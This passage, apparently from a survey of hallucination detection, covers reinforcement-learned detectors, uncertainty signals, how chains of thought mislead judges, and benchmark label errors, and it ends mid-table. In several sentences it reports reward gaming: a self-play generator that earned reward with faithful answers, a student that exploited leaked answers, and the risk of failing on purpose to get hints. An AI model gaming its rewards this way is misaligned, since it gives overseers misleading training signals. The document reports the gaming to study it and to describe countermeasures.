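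RL4HS's lead over GPT-5 also calls for caution. GPT-5 found more of the text that annotators had marked than any RL4HS model did, but it marked a great deal that they had not. Some of that extra text may contain real errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed. GPT-5 had only a prompt, whereas RL4HS had trained on RAGTruth's labels. When Su and colleagues left one of the three tasks out of training, their 7B model still did better on that task than Qwen reasoning models without this training, so it had learned something that carried over to a new task. But that task was still labelled under RAGTruth's annotation rules.

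### Hints from a teacher

If every attempt at a hard example scores zero, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from it. Dong and colleagues' method, Socratic Guided Policy Optimization (SOPO), deals with this by adding a second model as a teacher during training. When the student's attempt scores below a threshold, such as an F1 of 0.6, the teacher may comment on its reasoning and ask a guiding question, and the student tries again. For the bridge answer, the question might be "What does the source give as the reason for the closure?" The teacher has instructions not to reveal the answer.

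A student could learn to rely on hints or to fail on purpose to get them. To prevent this, training rewards the student with its average score over all its tries, reduced by a penalty for each extra try. Suppose the student first marks nothing in the bridge answer, scoring 0, and then marks both errors perfectly after a hint. The average is 0.5, and with a penalty of 20% the reward is 0.4, compared with 1 for getting it right the first time. The finished detector works alone and gives its answer in one try.

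Dong and colleagues trained three 4-billion-parameter students from the same starting point, each with a different method. Over ten runs of the RAGTruth test, span-level F1 averaged 63.3 for SOPO, 59.8 for CAPO and 59.5 for GRPO. CAPO's correction made almost no difference, possibly because these students had already learned to mark spans from worked examples and so were less likely to drift toward marking nothing. All ten runs used the same trained copy of each model, so the ranking could change if the training were repeated.

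The guiding questions mattered more than the critical comments. F1 was 62.3 with questions alone and 59.5 with comments alone. When the teacher could reveal the answer, the student earned similar rewards by the end of training but scored only 61.7 on the test, probably because it had learned to use the leaked answers.

LettuceDetect's larger model, which writes no reasoning, scored 58.9 on the same test. That is slightly above the 14-billion-parameter RL4HS model and 4.4 points below SOPO. The average hides a large difference between tasks:

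| Detector | Summaries | Question answering | Database records |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect (large) | 44.6 | 64.4 | 60.0 |
| RL4HS, 14B | 57.6 | 54.8 | 62.6 |
| SOPO, 4B | 55.7 | 63.9 | 66.0 |

On question answering, the tagger matches or beats both reasoning detectors, so there is little reason to use one for that task. The tagger does much worse on summaries.

SOPO's advantage is smaller on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets for checking claims against documents, where its balanced accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 72.6% for GRPO. The small MiniCheck model, which writes no reasoning, had already reached 74.7% on an earlier version of the collection.

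### Training against an opponent

RL4HS and SOPO depend on human labels, which are expensive. Yang and colleagues' method, Hallucination Self-Play, generates new training examples using two competing copies of one model. One copy, the generator, writes answers that contradict a document or go beyond it, and the other, the detector, tries to identify them.

The detector checks each answer ten times. The generator's reward is 1 − *a*, where *a* is the share of checks that catch the hallucination, except that the reward is 0 when *a* = 0. A hallucination caught in one check out of ten therefore gives a reward of 0.9. This steers the generator toward examples that are difficult but still possible to learn from.

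The generator soon learned that it could earn rewards more easily by writing faithful answers, which the detector seldom flags and which were therefore rewarded as if they were well-hidden hallucinations. Yang and colleagues therefore give the reward only if the answer omits the known correct answer or names something that appears in neither the question nor the document. They also penalize refusals and empty replies. In a hand check of ten answers, nine were real hallucinations with these safeguards, compared with none when the condition on the reward was removed.

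The detector's reward depends only on whether its overall verdict is right. There are no spans to compare, because a small generator can't reliably mark its own errors. Rewarding only the verdict also avoids the lopsided span reward. Balanced numbers of clean and hallucinated answers help keep the detector from favouring either verdict.

After a model had learned from its own successful reasoning, three rounds of self-play raised its response-level F1 on RAGTruth from 67.4 to 74.3, about the same as GPT-4o with reasoning. The generator has to keep improving for self-play to work. In a separate test, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on LLM-AggreFact rose from 82.5 to 84.4 after two rounds of self-play, but fell to 73.6 when the generator stayed the same.

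Yang and colleagues' best detector on RAGTruth marks spans directly, without reasoning first. It scored 78.9 after supervised training and 80.5 after one round of self-play. The comparison with their reasoning detector is not a fair test of reasoning, because the direct detector learned from RAGTruth's human labels while the reasoning one started from a small set of its own rationales. But it does show that a direct detector with good labels can beat a reasoning detector without them.

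### Cost

Eliav and colleagues say that CLATTER uses far more tokens than a plain prompt, but they give no figures. Reinforcement learning can increase token use further, because reasoning tends to get longer as training continues. SOPO's penalty on extra tries kept the reasoning to about 1,700 tokens, still several times the length of a typical RAGTruth response. The finished model wrote 40% fewer tokens and answered in about half the time, but training it took 19% more computation.

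The way an evaluator divides the work also affects how much compute it takes. Checking the seven bridge claims separately requires seven rationales, whereas a span detector writes one for the whole answer. It can make sense to run a checker that needs less compute first and use reasoning only for claims with scores near the threshold, as long as the evaluator also rechecks a few confident verdicts. Otherwise, the first checker's confident mistakes will go unnoticed.

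### Whether the rationale explains the verdict

A written rationale shows which passage a detector cites, and a reader can easily catch an invented quotation by searching the source for it. But a rationale can be wrong even when the verdict is right. The rewards in RL4HS and Hallucination Self-Play depend on the final answer, so a model can earn the full reward with poor reasoning. Yang and colleagues also chose the rationales for their detector's initial training by whether the resulting spans covered the ones humans had marked, so a rationale with bad reasoning could be selected if it led to the right spans.

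In an example from Su and colleagues, a model described a restaurant called Benchmark Eatery as offering catering, which its database record doesn't list. Before training, the detector wrongly stated that the record included catering. After training, it correctly marked "catering services", and Su and colleagues describe its reasoning as "genuine, faithful, and semantically grounded". Yet the rationale doesn't mention that catering is missing from the record, only that the phrase is "inconsistent" and might be a typographical error. It also accepts the restaurant's "cozy atmosphere" as matching the data, although neither the record nor the customer reviews describe the place that way. A reader would learn from this rationale which words to check but not why they are wrong.

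In the rationales that Eliav and colleagues read, the verdict always followed from the labels on the parts, but a model could produce the same consistency by choosing a verdict first and then writing labels to match. Rationales written to fit a known answer also seem to make poor training data. Dong and colleagues had a large model write explanations for answers it was given, and a student model trained on them scored 50.1, compared with 63.3 for SOPO.

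An evaluator can test a rationale by changing the evidence it cites. If a detector accepts the claim "reopened two years later" and cites the source's dates of 2019 and 2021, changing 2021 to 2024 in the source should reverse the verdict. If the verdict stays the same, the detector was relying on something else, perhaps its memory or the general resemblance between the claim and the source. A reversal shows that the date mattered, but not that the detector used it the way the rationale describes.

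## Checking answers that come with a chain of thought

Many models now reason at length before they answer, so an evaluator often receives a chain of thought with the answer. The reasoning tends to make answers more accurate, but it can also make the remaining errors harder to detect, because it weakens the signs of uncertainty that reference-free detectors look for and can lead a judge model to accept a wrong answer.

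### Signs of uncertainty

Suppose a model has to give the Harlow Bridge's opening year from memory, and a reference-free detector has to decide whether it is guessing.

The easiest sign of a guess to compute is a low token probability. A model gives each token a probability as it writes, and perplexity summarizes these over an answer of *n* tokens as exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*. Perplexity is 1 if every token had a probability of 1, and 2 if every token had a probability of one half. A high value may only mean that the model could have worded the answer differently. For example, "opened in 1932" and "dates from 1932" split the probability between them even though they give the same year.

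SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) checks a response by comparing it with other responses that the model gives to the same prompt. One version uses an entailment classifier to estimate whether the other responses support a statement, and another uses a prompted language model. A statement that few of the other responses support is probably a guess.

Semantic entropy also uses repeated answers, but it groups them by meaning first. Two answers belong to the same group if each follows from the other, so "1932" and "it opened in 1932" count as one. The formula is the one that DecMetrics uses for a list of claims, −Σ *P* ln *P*, but *P* is now the share of answers in each group, and a high value is a bad sign. Suppose that five out of ten answers give 1932, three give 1923 and two give 1942:

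−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0, and if they give ten different years, it is ln 10, or 2.30.

Semantic entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the question, not how well its samples support a particular answer. In the example, the answers 1932 and 1942 both get an entropy of 1.03, although five samples agree with the first and only two with the second. Someone who wants to score individual claims should therefore count how many samples support each one.

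*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* compared several ways of doing this. Five models each wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, with ten extra samples per prompt. The table gives the AUROC of each kind of method, the chance that a randomly chosen correct claim gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. Each range covers the five models, using the best version of the method for each model.

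| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability that a sample entails the claim | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Graph linking claims to the samples that support them | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Turning the claim into a question and comparing repeated answers | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Average probability that a sample entails the whole sentence | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |

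The first method is the simplest and does about as well as the graph method, which requires splitting every sample into claims. Using more than five samples added little. The question method, which includes the long-form version of semantic entropy, has trouble when a question has several right answers. For example, "Katherine Ryan was an actor" becomes "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", and the model can correctly answer "comedian" one time and "writer" the next.

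These scores are more useful for ranking claims than as probabilities. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%, but a score of 0.8 does not mean a claim has an 80% chance of being right. The AUROC figures also depend on correctness labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which compared the claims with Wikipedia.

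### How reasoning changes the signs

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested what happens to such signals when the model reasons before answering. They began with multiple-choice questions, where they could read the probability of each option directly. The table compares direct answers with answers after step-by-step reasoning on ARC-Challenge (science questions) and MMLU (questions from many academic and professional subjects). Entropy here measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options.

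| Model | Test | Accuracy | Fall in entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Challenge | 90.5% → 97.7% | 72% | 0.86 → 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 80.8% → 91.6% | 54% | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | ARC-Challenge | 67.4% → 87.9% | 93% | 0.78 → 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MMLU | 54.6% → 77.4% | 87% | 0.72 → 0.64 |

The models made fewer mistakes, but their confidence became a worse guide to which answers were wrong. A likely reason is that once a model has written an argument for option B, "B" is the natural next token whether or not the argument is sound. The model was uncertain about which line of reasoning to follow, and the probability of the final token no longer reflects that uncertainty. Sampling several complete responses can still reveal it, because the model may reason differently each time.

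Part of the fall in AUROC may also be a selection effect. If reasoning mostly corrects answers the model was unsure of, the remaining errors will be the confident ones, which were always hard to detect. Selection can't explain everything, though. Cheng and colleagues describe a model that wrongly answered that the Earth is closest to the Sun in summer. It gave the same answer after reasoning, but the detector's hallucination score dropped from high to average.

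Fewer errors can go unnoticed even when detection gets weaker. On ARC-Challenge, Llama's errors fell from 95 to 23 per 1,000 questions. If a detector caught 60% of them before and only 40% after, the number of missed errors would still fall from 38 to 14.

The main experiment covered open questions from three datasets and news summaries from a fourth. Cheng and colleagues tried three reasoning prompts on four open models and scored the results with eight detectors, judging the correctness of answers in two ways. AUROC fell in 440 of the 768 resulting comparisons (57%), modestly more than the half or so expected if the prompts had no effect.

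The result also depends on how correctness was judged. For the seven detectors with separate counts, AUROC fell in 66% of comparisons when a correct answer had to match the wording of the known one, but in only 53% when it had to match the meaning. The evidence that detectors generally get weaker is therefore much stronger in the multiple-choice tests than in the open-ended ones.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that detection methods based on the model's assessment of its own answer degrade most when the model reasons before answering. For example, a model gave the wrong title for Walter Matthau's first film. When it reasoned first, it wrote that it was relying on sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, and its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Resampling the answer still produced the right title, *The Kentuckian*, in 3 of 15 attempts for one detector and 1 of 20 for another.

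Cheng and colleagues also conclude that comparing repeated answers is the most robust approach, but their counts support this only partly. AUROC fell in 56 of 96 comparisons for the version of SelfCheckGPT with an entailment classifier and in 68 for the prompted version, but in only 41 for one method that reads the model's internal states. Evaluators should set any detector's threshold on responses written with the same reasoning settings as the ones they want to check. Cheng and colleagues found that reasoning can push the scores so close together that nearly every response would fall on the same side of a threshold set without it.

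Reasoning can also introduce errors. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, ran Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, 11.7% of all answers changed from wrong to right and 7.5% changed from right to wrong, a net gain of about four percentage points. For the largest model they tested, with 32 billion parameters, 6.3% still changed from right to wrong. In mathematics, a model can often derive the answer from the question, but reasoning can't supply a fact that the model doesn't know. When reasoning led the model away from a right answer, it often included phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure".

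### Using the reasoning to find errors

Later detectors try to recover the hidden signal from the reasoning. In *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a well-supported answer should survive a small disturbance. They add random noise to the model's internal state at the end of its reasoning, then let it answer. If the answer changes, the original was probably fragile.

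Repeating this for every answer would be slow, so the method uses the disturbed answers only for training. A small added component learns to place internal states that lead to the same answer close together and states that lead to different answers far apart. An existing detector then reads the adjusted states, and checking a new answer requires no extra samples. The table gives AUROC for Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), TriviaQA and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Contrast-Consistent Search is a detector that reads internal states and learns without correctness labels.

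| Detector | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Contrast-Consistent Search, original states | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Contrast-Consistent Search, adjusted states | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

SelfCheckGPT does little better than guessing here. A method that loses little when a model reasons may still be too weak to use.

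*Reasoning Denoiser* (Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, 2026) removes most of the reasoning before the detector runs. Long chains of thought contain many steps that are irrelevant or that later steps repeat. To find them, Fang and colleagues measure attention, the weight that the model gives each earlier token when it writes the end of its answer. Useful steps received about twice as much attention as repeated ones and three times as much as irrelevant ones. A small network learns from these weights which steps to drop.

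Detection on TruthfulQA worked best with about 70% of the reasoning steps removed. Filtering raised the AUROC of four detectors by 0.05 to 0.19. Removing steps at random made all four worse, so the benefit doesn't come simply from shortening the text.

Both methods show that reasoning can hide the signal from simple scores without destroying it. But they improve on a good baseline by less than the headline gains suggest. On TruthfulQA, a probe, which is a small classifier trained on internal states from answers labelled right or wrong, scored 0.79 in one study and 0.80 in the other, while the new methods scored 0.84 and 0.86. Each test used only about 200 TruthfulQA questions, and Zhang and colleagues' method scored 0.87 in their own test but 0.82 in Fang and colleagues'. A difference of a few points is therefore not a good reason to choose one such detector over another. Neither method can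 be used in this form on a closed model, because both read the model's internal states.

### How visible reasoning sways a judge

An evaluator who uses a judge model has to decide whether to show it the reasoning behind an answer. The reasoning could help the judge find a mistake, but a fluent argument could also persuade it to accept a wrong answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested this with 500 questions from each of several datasets. The judges had no reference and gave their verdicts without reasoning first.

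In one test, Qwen3-8B judged Qwen3-32B's answers to Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google. Of the answers, 35.6% were correct. Qwen3-8B accepted 63.8% of them when given the answers alone and 93.6% when also given the reasoning. Its accuracy as a judge fell from 54.6% to 41.2%, not far above the 35.6% it would have got by accepting everything. Of the 322 wrong answers, it accepted 184 without the reasoning and 292 with it.

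Stronger judges were harder to mislead, but only when a weaker model had written the reasoning. The table gives more results on Natural Questions, with and without the reasoning.

| Judge | Model that answered | Correct answers | Answers accepted | Agreement with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B | 23.2% | 44.0% → 41.2% | 74.0% → 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 23.2% | 55.8% → 35.4% | 63.4% → 76.2% |
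| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 23.2% | 43.0% → 18.8% | 75.8% → 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.4% | 52.8% → 91.6% | 88.0% → 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.4% | 46.0% → 95.8% | 80.4% → 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.4% | 48.8% → 69.8% | 90.0% → 55.8% |

When shown Qwen3-8B's reasoning, two of the three judges found errors they had missed without it. DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled all three, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement fell by 34 points. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organized even when it leads to a wrong answer. These judges are no longer current, and newer ones may be harder to mislead, but newer models probably also write more convincing arguments.

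When most answers are right, a judge can reach high agreement by accepting nearly all of them. On GSM8K, where 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct, showing the reasoning raised the same model's agreement as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6%, because it then accepted 99% of the answers. On a harder mathematics test with 70 right and 70 wrong answers, showing the reasoning lowered its agreement from 67.9% to 57.9%. Anyone testing a judge should therefore include plenty of wrong answers and report the share it accepts.

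#### Adding irrelevant sentences and errors

To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues inserted four sentences of general knowledge into Qwen3-8B's reasoning that were true but irrelevant to the question. One stated that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. They then introduced errors into the sentences, such as changing 365 days to 100. The answers stayed the same throughout, and 44.8% of them were correct. The table shows the share of answers each judge accepted when the sentences came at the start of the reasoning.

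| Judge | Original reasoning | True sentences added | Most errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 47.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen3-8B accepted fewer answers when the reasoning contained errors, but true, irrelevant sentences caused most of the drop. GPT-4o accepted only 18.4% of correct answers, having rejected more than half of them because of these irrelevant sentences. When the same sentences came at the end of the reasoning, it accepted 39.2%. The judges were partly grading how coherent the reasoning looked instead of whether the answer was right.

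The prompt probably made the stronger judges look harsher than they were. It told them to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, and Tu and colleagues counted every "uncertain" as a rejection. A cautious judge that could not confirm an answer would therefore be counted as calling it wrong.

The safest default is to withhold the reasoning from the judge and give it a reference instead. If there is no reference, the evaluator can run the judge on a labelled sample with and without the reasoning. The sample should come from the model under test, since GPT-4o's results show that a judge can handle one model's reasoning and fail on another's. Tu and colleagues did not test judges that had a source to consult or that reasoned before deciding, and either might reduce the effect.

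### Checking the reasoning itself

The steps of a chain of thought are statements too, so an evaluator could check them as claims. Suppose someone asks how long the Harlow Bridge was closed, and the model's chain of thought reads: "The source says it closed in 2019 and reopened in 2021. The closure followed a collision. So it was closed for about two years." The source supports the answer but not the second step.

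*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) is a benchmark of chains of thought for questions that a model can answer using supplied text. A step counts as faithful only if the text supports or logically implies every claim the step introduces. Human annotators labelled 2,044 steps in 437 chains of thought from ten models. Among the chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer.

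That share shows that a correct answer is poor evidence of sound reasoning, but it isn't an estimate for ordinary use. Pham and colleagues chose chains on which three judge models had disagreed, so the test contains unusually many borderline steps.

They also sorted the errors by type. When models had to connect facts from several passages, the most common error was a claim with no support in the text, like the collision. When models had to reason logically from one passage, they most often misread its argument or drew a conclusion stronger than it allowed. An ordinary claim check may miss this last kind of error if each fact is right and only the step from one to the next is wrong.

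Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at finding unfaithful steps, with an F1 of 81.5. The small Qwen3-8B scored 49.6, which rose to 71.2 after training on 6,915 chains that judge models had labelled. Adding a list of error types to the prompt raised Gemma 4 31B's F1 from 68.8 to 77.5. Gemma did better judging the whole chain at once than judging each step separately, but another model did slightly better with separate steps.

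Whether to check the reasoning steps depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone measuring the accuracy of what users read should check only the answer, unless users also read the reasoning. Someone training a model has more reason to check the steps. Pham and colleagues found that rewarding a 1.7-billion-parameter model only for correct answers lowered the share of faithful steps from 68% to 64%, as scored by one judge. Adding a reward for faithful steps raised the share to 75% and improved the answers.

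Evaluators should score the steps and the answer separately. The original bridge answer has five supported claims out of seven, or 71%. If it came with 30 reasoning steps, 29 of them supported, a combined score would be 34 out of 37, or 92%, which would hide the errors in the answer. Evaluators also need a rule for tentative steps, such as "Perhaps it reopened in 2020? No, the source says 2021." Here the model raises a false claim and then rejects it, so counting the first sentence as a hallucination would penalize the model for checking its work.

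#### Detecting errors as the model reasons

Streaming detection scores each step as the model writes it, so that a system could intervene before an error reaches the answer. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained two probes on the internal states of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One estimates whether the current step introduces an error, and the other estimates whether the reasoning so far depends on one. In the bridge example, the first probe's score should rise at the collision and then fall, while the second's should stay high only if later steps depend on the collision.

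The step probe had an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.93. The other probe's prediction at the end of the reasoning had a lower AUROC for two of the models, 0.73 and 0.81, but reached 0.92 for the third. Claude 4.5 supplied the labels, and people checked only a sample. The labelling also took into account whether the final answer was right, which could have made Claude more likely to fault steps that led to a wrong answer.

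Early errors are the most useful to catch, but the step probe missed most of them. With Llama-3.1-8B, it caught about a third of the errors in the first third of the reasoning and over 80% of those in the last third. This may be due more to the fixed threshold of 0.5 than to a lack of signal, since the probe ranked early steps better than late ones (an AUROC of about 0.89 against 0.82). Errors are rarer early on, so the probe seldom gives early steps a high probability of error. A lower threshold for these steps would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

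The probe that tracks the reasoning as a whole responds slowly when the model corrects an error. In one example, the step score fell as soon as the model corrected itself, but the overall score took several more sound steps to return to a low level. A system that stopped the model whenever the overall score was high would sometimes cut off reasoning that the model had already corrected.

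## Where detectors and human annotators disagree

Researchers usually score a detector against human labels, so every disagreement counts as the detector's mistake. But annotators sometimes overlook a sentence in the source, and two careful annotators can read the same claim differently. Several groups have rechecked disputed cases to find out whether the detector or the annotator was right.

### Rechecking 14 benchmarks

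For *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo and colleagues drew 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, each a document paired with a statement that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. They had already removed statements too vague to check and statements copied almost word for word from the document. Rechecking took about four minutes per example, so they used language models to choose which ones to inspect:

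1. Four models checked every statement and explained their verdicts. In 40% of the examples, at least one model disagreed with the human label.
2. GPT-4o-mini assessed the explanations with three separate prompts. One asked whether the explanation covered the whole statement, one whether the verdict followed from the reasoning, and one whether each step was sound. The 344 examples that passed all three went to human reviewers.
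3. Two of the researchers reviewed each example. They decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable.

When both reviewers found nothing debatable in an example, it counted as mislabelled if both judged the reasoning correct, and as a model error if both judged it wrong. All other examples counted as ambiguous. The reviewers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the examples, so the team rechecked disagreements that might have been mistakes.

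| Outcome | Examples | Share of those inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% |
| Mislabelled | 117 | 34% |
| Model error | 68 | 20% |

Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous examples by their main cause:

- **Contextual (38%):** the document is incomplete or indirect. For example, it gives only a surname and the statement gives a full name.
- **Linguistic (30%):** a word or sentence has more than one reasonable reading.
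- **Knowledge (20%):** the verdict depends on a fact that the document leaves out, such as that H₂O is water.
- **Numerical (10%):** the verdict depends on how much rounding is acceptable, as with "about 400 metres" for the Harlow Bridge.

A few cases fit none of these categories, including one that depends on whether the reader knows that "United" and "Red Devils" are the same football club. A written rule could settle most of the numerical cases in advance, but it would help less with sentences that have two meanings.

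Most of the corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported". Among news summaries from the AggreFact-CNN benchmark, supported examples rose from 47 to 62 and unsupported ones fell from 47 to 21, with the other 12 ambiguous. This pattern may be due to the models as much as the annotators. Without worked examples, most of the models accepted the large majority of ambiguous statements, and a lenient model mainly helps find labels that are too strict.

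Together, the mislabelled and ambiguous cases make up 16% of the 1,749 examples. Seo and colleagues warn against treating this as the error rate of the original benchmarks, because they filtered and rebalanced the data and did not inspect every example.

### How cleaning the labels changed the ranking

Seo and colleagues corrected the mislabelled examples and moved the ambiguous ones into a separate set, GrayFacts. They called the cleaned set ClearFacts. The table gives macro F1 scores for the top five of the nine detectors they ranked. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements. None of the language models were given worked examples in this comparison.

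| Detector | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1 → 1 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2 → 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3 → 2 |
| Qwen 32B, trained to reason | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4 → 3 |
| Llama 70B, trained to reason | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5 → 4 |

MiniCheck improved, but the larger models improved more, evidently because bad labels had hidden some of their advantage. However, the procedure favoured them, because it looked for bad labels only where a large language model had disagreed with the label. A wrong label that lowered only MiniCheck's score would have stayed in the data. Seo and colleagues reduced this bias by leaving the four models used to choose the examples out of the ranking, but other large models may well disagree with the same labels.

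The GrayFacts scores also need careful interpretation. Against the original labels, o1 scored 9.4, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5 and MiniCheck scored 30.9. Seo and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks have different conventions for borderline cases. A simpler explanation for the low scores is selection, as GrayFacts contains only examples whose labels at least one language model rejected. Disagreement between models is better evidence that the examples are ambiguous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 agreed on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts.

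### Errors that remain after cleaning

With cleaner labels, a low score is more likely to be caused by detector errors. MiniCheck was weak on claims that take several steps to check. These came mainly from CoverBench, which includes tables and other complex formats, and Hover, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles.

| Detector | 11 LLM-AggreFact datasets | CoverBench | Hover | All of ClearFacts |
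|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 with worked examples | 90.9 | 78.5 | 87.9 | 88.7 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 86.7 | 60.0 | 76.8 | 81.2 |
| ClearCheck (8B) | 87.1 | 67.9 | 84.3 | 83.8 |

Seo and colleagues trained ClearCheck to narrow this gap. They generated its training data with a language model, which took a fact from a Wikipedia article, such as "Computers can execute programs", asked a question about it ("What is a computer program?") and answered it from another article. Repeating this produced a chain of facts, and the model then wrote a statement that depended on several of them. To create unsupported examples, they removed some of the articles or changed a detail in the statement.

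ClearCheck was trained on 25,200 new examples and 57,000 from an existing entailment dataset. The same Llama model trained on the entailment data alone scored 81.1 overall, so the new examples added 2.7 points, mostly through gains on CoverBench and Hover. ClearCheck still scores far below o1 on CoverBench.

In the 68 examples that reviewers classed as model errors, the most common mistake was overlooking a detail of the statement (47%), followed by misreading the evidence (37%). The rest were overgeneralizations and numerical errors.

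### When the detector applies a different rule

A detector and an annotator can also disagree because one checks faithfulness to the reference and the other checks factual correctness. If the reference answer for the Harlow Bridge's opening year is just "1932", a reply that correctly adds the bridge's length fails a strict faithfulness check, because the reference doesn't mention the length, but passes a factual one.

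Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how often this happens. Three small models each answered 300 questions that had short reference answers, and a human annotator labelled all 900 replies. A reply counted as hallucinated if it contradicted the reference or contained a specific false claim. A second annotator labelled 300 of the replies, and kappa between the two annotators was 0.81.

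The researchers then compared automatic labels with the first annotator's. They gave each judge model two prompts, one for faithfulness to the reference and one for factual correctness. They also tested an entailment classifier and ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. The table gives the total errors across all 900 replies and the range of kappa across the three models that wrote them.

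| Label source | Correct replies flagged | Hallucinated replies passed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 381 | 4 | 0.02–0.31 |
| GPT-5.4, correctness prompt | 76 | 47 | 0.62–0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini, faithfulness prompt | 255 | 15 | 0.19–0.53 |
| GPT-5-mini, correctness prompt | 58 | 66 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 84 | 43 | 0.69–0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness prompt | 54 | 58 | 0.71–0.76 |
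| Strict entailment classifier | 468 | 6 | 0.03–0.05 |
| ROUGE-L | 63 | 195 | 0.35–0.47 |

Changing the rule from faithfulness to correctness removed about two thirds of GPT-5.4's disagreements with the annotator. The correctness prompt was also more detailed, so the researchers tested GPT-5-mini with a detailed faithfulness prompt and a brief correctness prompt. The rule affected the results, but the amount of detail had no detectable effect. Claude Opus 4.7's judgments changed much less, apparently because it had applied the faithfulness prompt less literally.

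The 381 flags are errors only if the goal is to measure correctness. Many would be right under a strict faithfulness rule, but Valjakka and colleagues did not collect human labels for that rule. A better prompt can't make a weak judge reliable. Even with the correctness prompt, Llama-3-8B passed 117 of the 153 hallucinated replies written by Mistral-7B.

### Borderline summaries

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, gave annotators more options than "hallucinated" and "consistent". Their 11 annotators, most of them specialists, labelled 660 summaries, ten for each of 66 short passages. They divided the problems they found into three classes:

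- **Unwanted:** the passage contradicts the words, or the words are unsupported and have no other justification.
- **Benign:** the words are clearly unsupported, but they are true or sensible enough that a reader would accept them.
- **Questionable:** people could reasonably disagree about whether this is a hallucination at all.

A model's ranking can depend on whether the evaluator counts benign and questionable hallucinations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an unwanted hallucination in 49% of its summaries, which placed it fourth of the ten models. With the other two classes included, its rate was 84% and it tied for seventh.

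Bao and colleagues tested 12 detectors, counting questionable summaries as hallucinated and benign ones as consistent. Balanced accuracy ranged from 45% to 58%, little different from guessing. They had chosen passages whose summaries divided popular detectors, so the same detectors would score much higher on ordinary summaries. But the selection doesn't fully explain the low scores, because versions of MiniCheck, which wasn't used to choose the passages, also reached only 55%.

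Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, later scored detectors on an enlarged set of 750 summaries and left out the benign and questionable ones. Without labelled examples, o3-mini scored highest, at 68.8%. Their method, FaithJudge, shows the judge model the annotators' marks on other summaries of the same article. With nine such summaries, o3-mini reached 84.0%.

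The next table shows how often FaithJudge flagged a summary in each class, including the two that the score leaves out.

| Annotators' label | Summaries | Flagged by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 203 | 13% |
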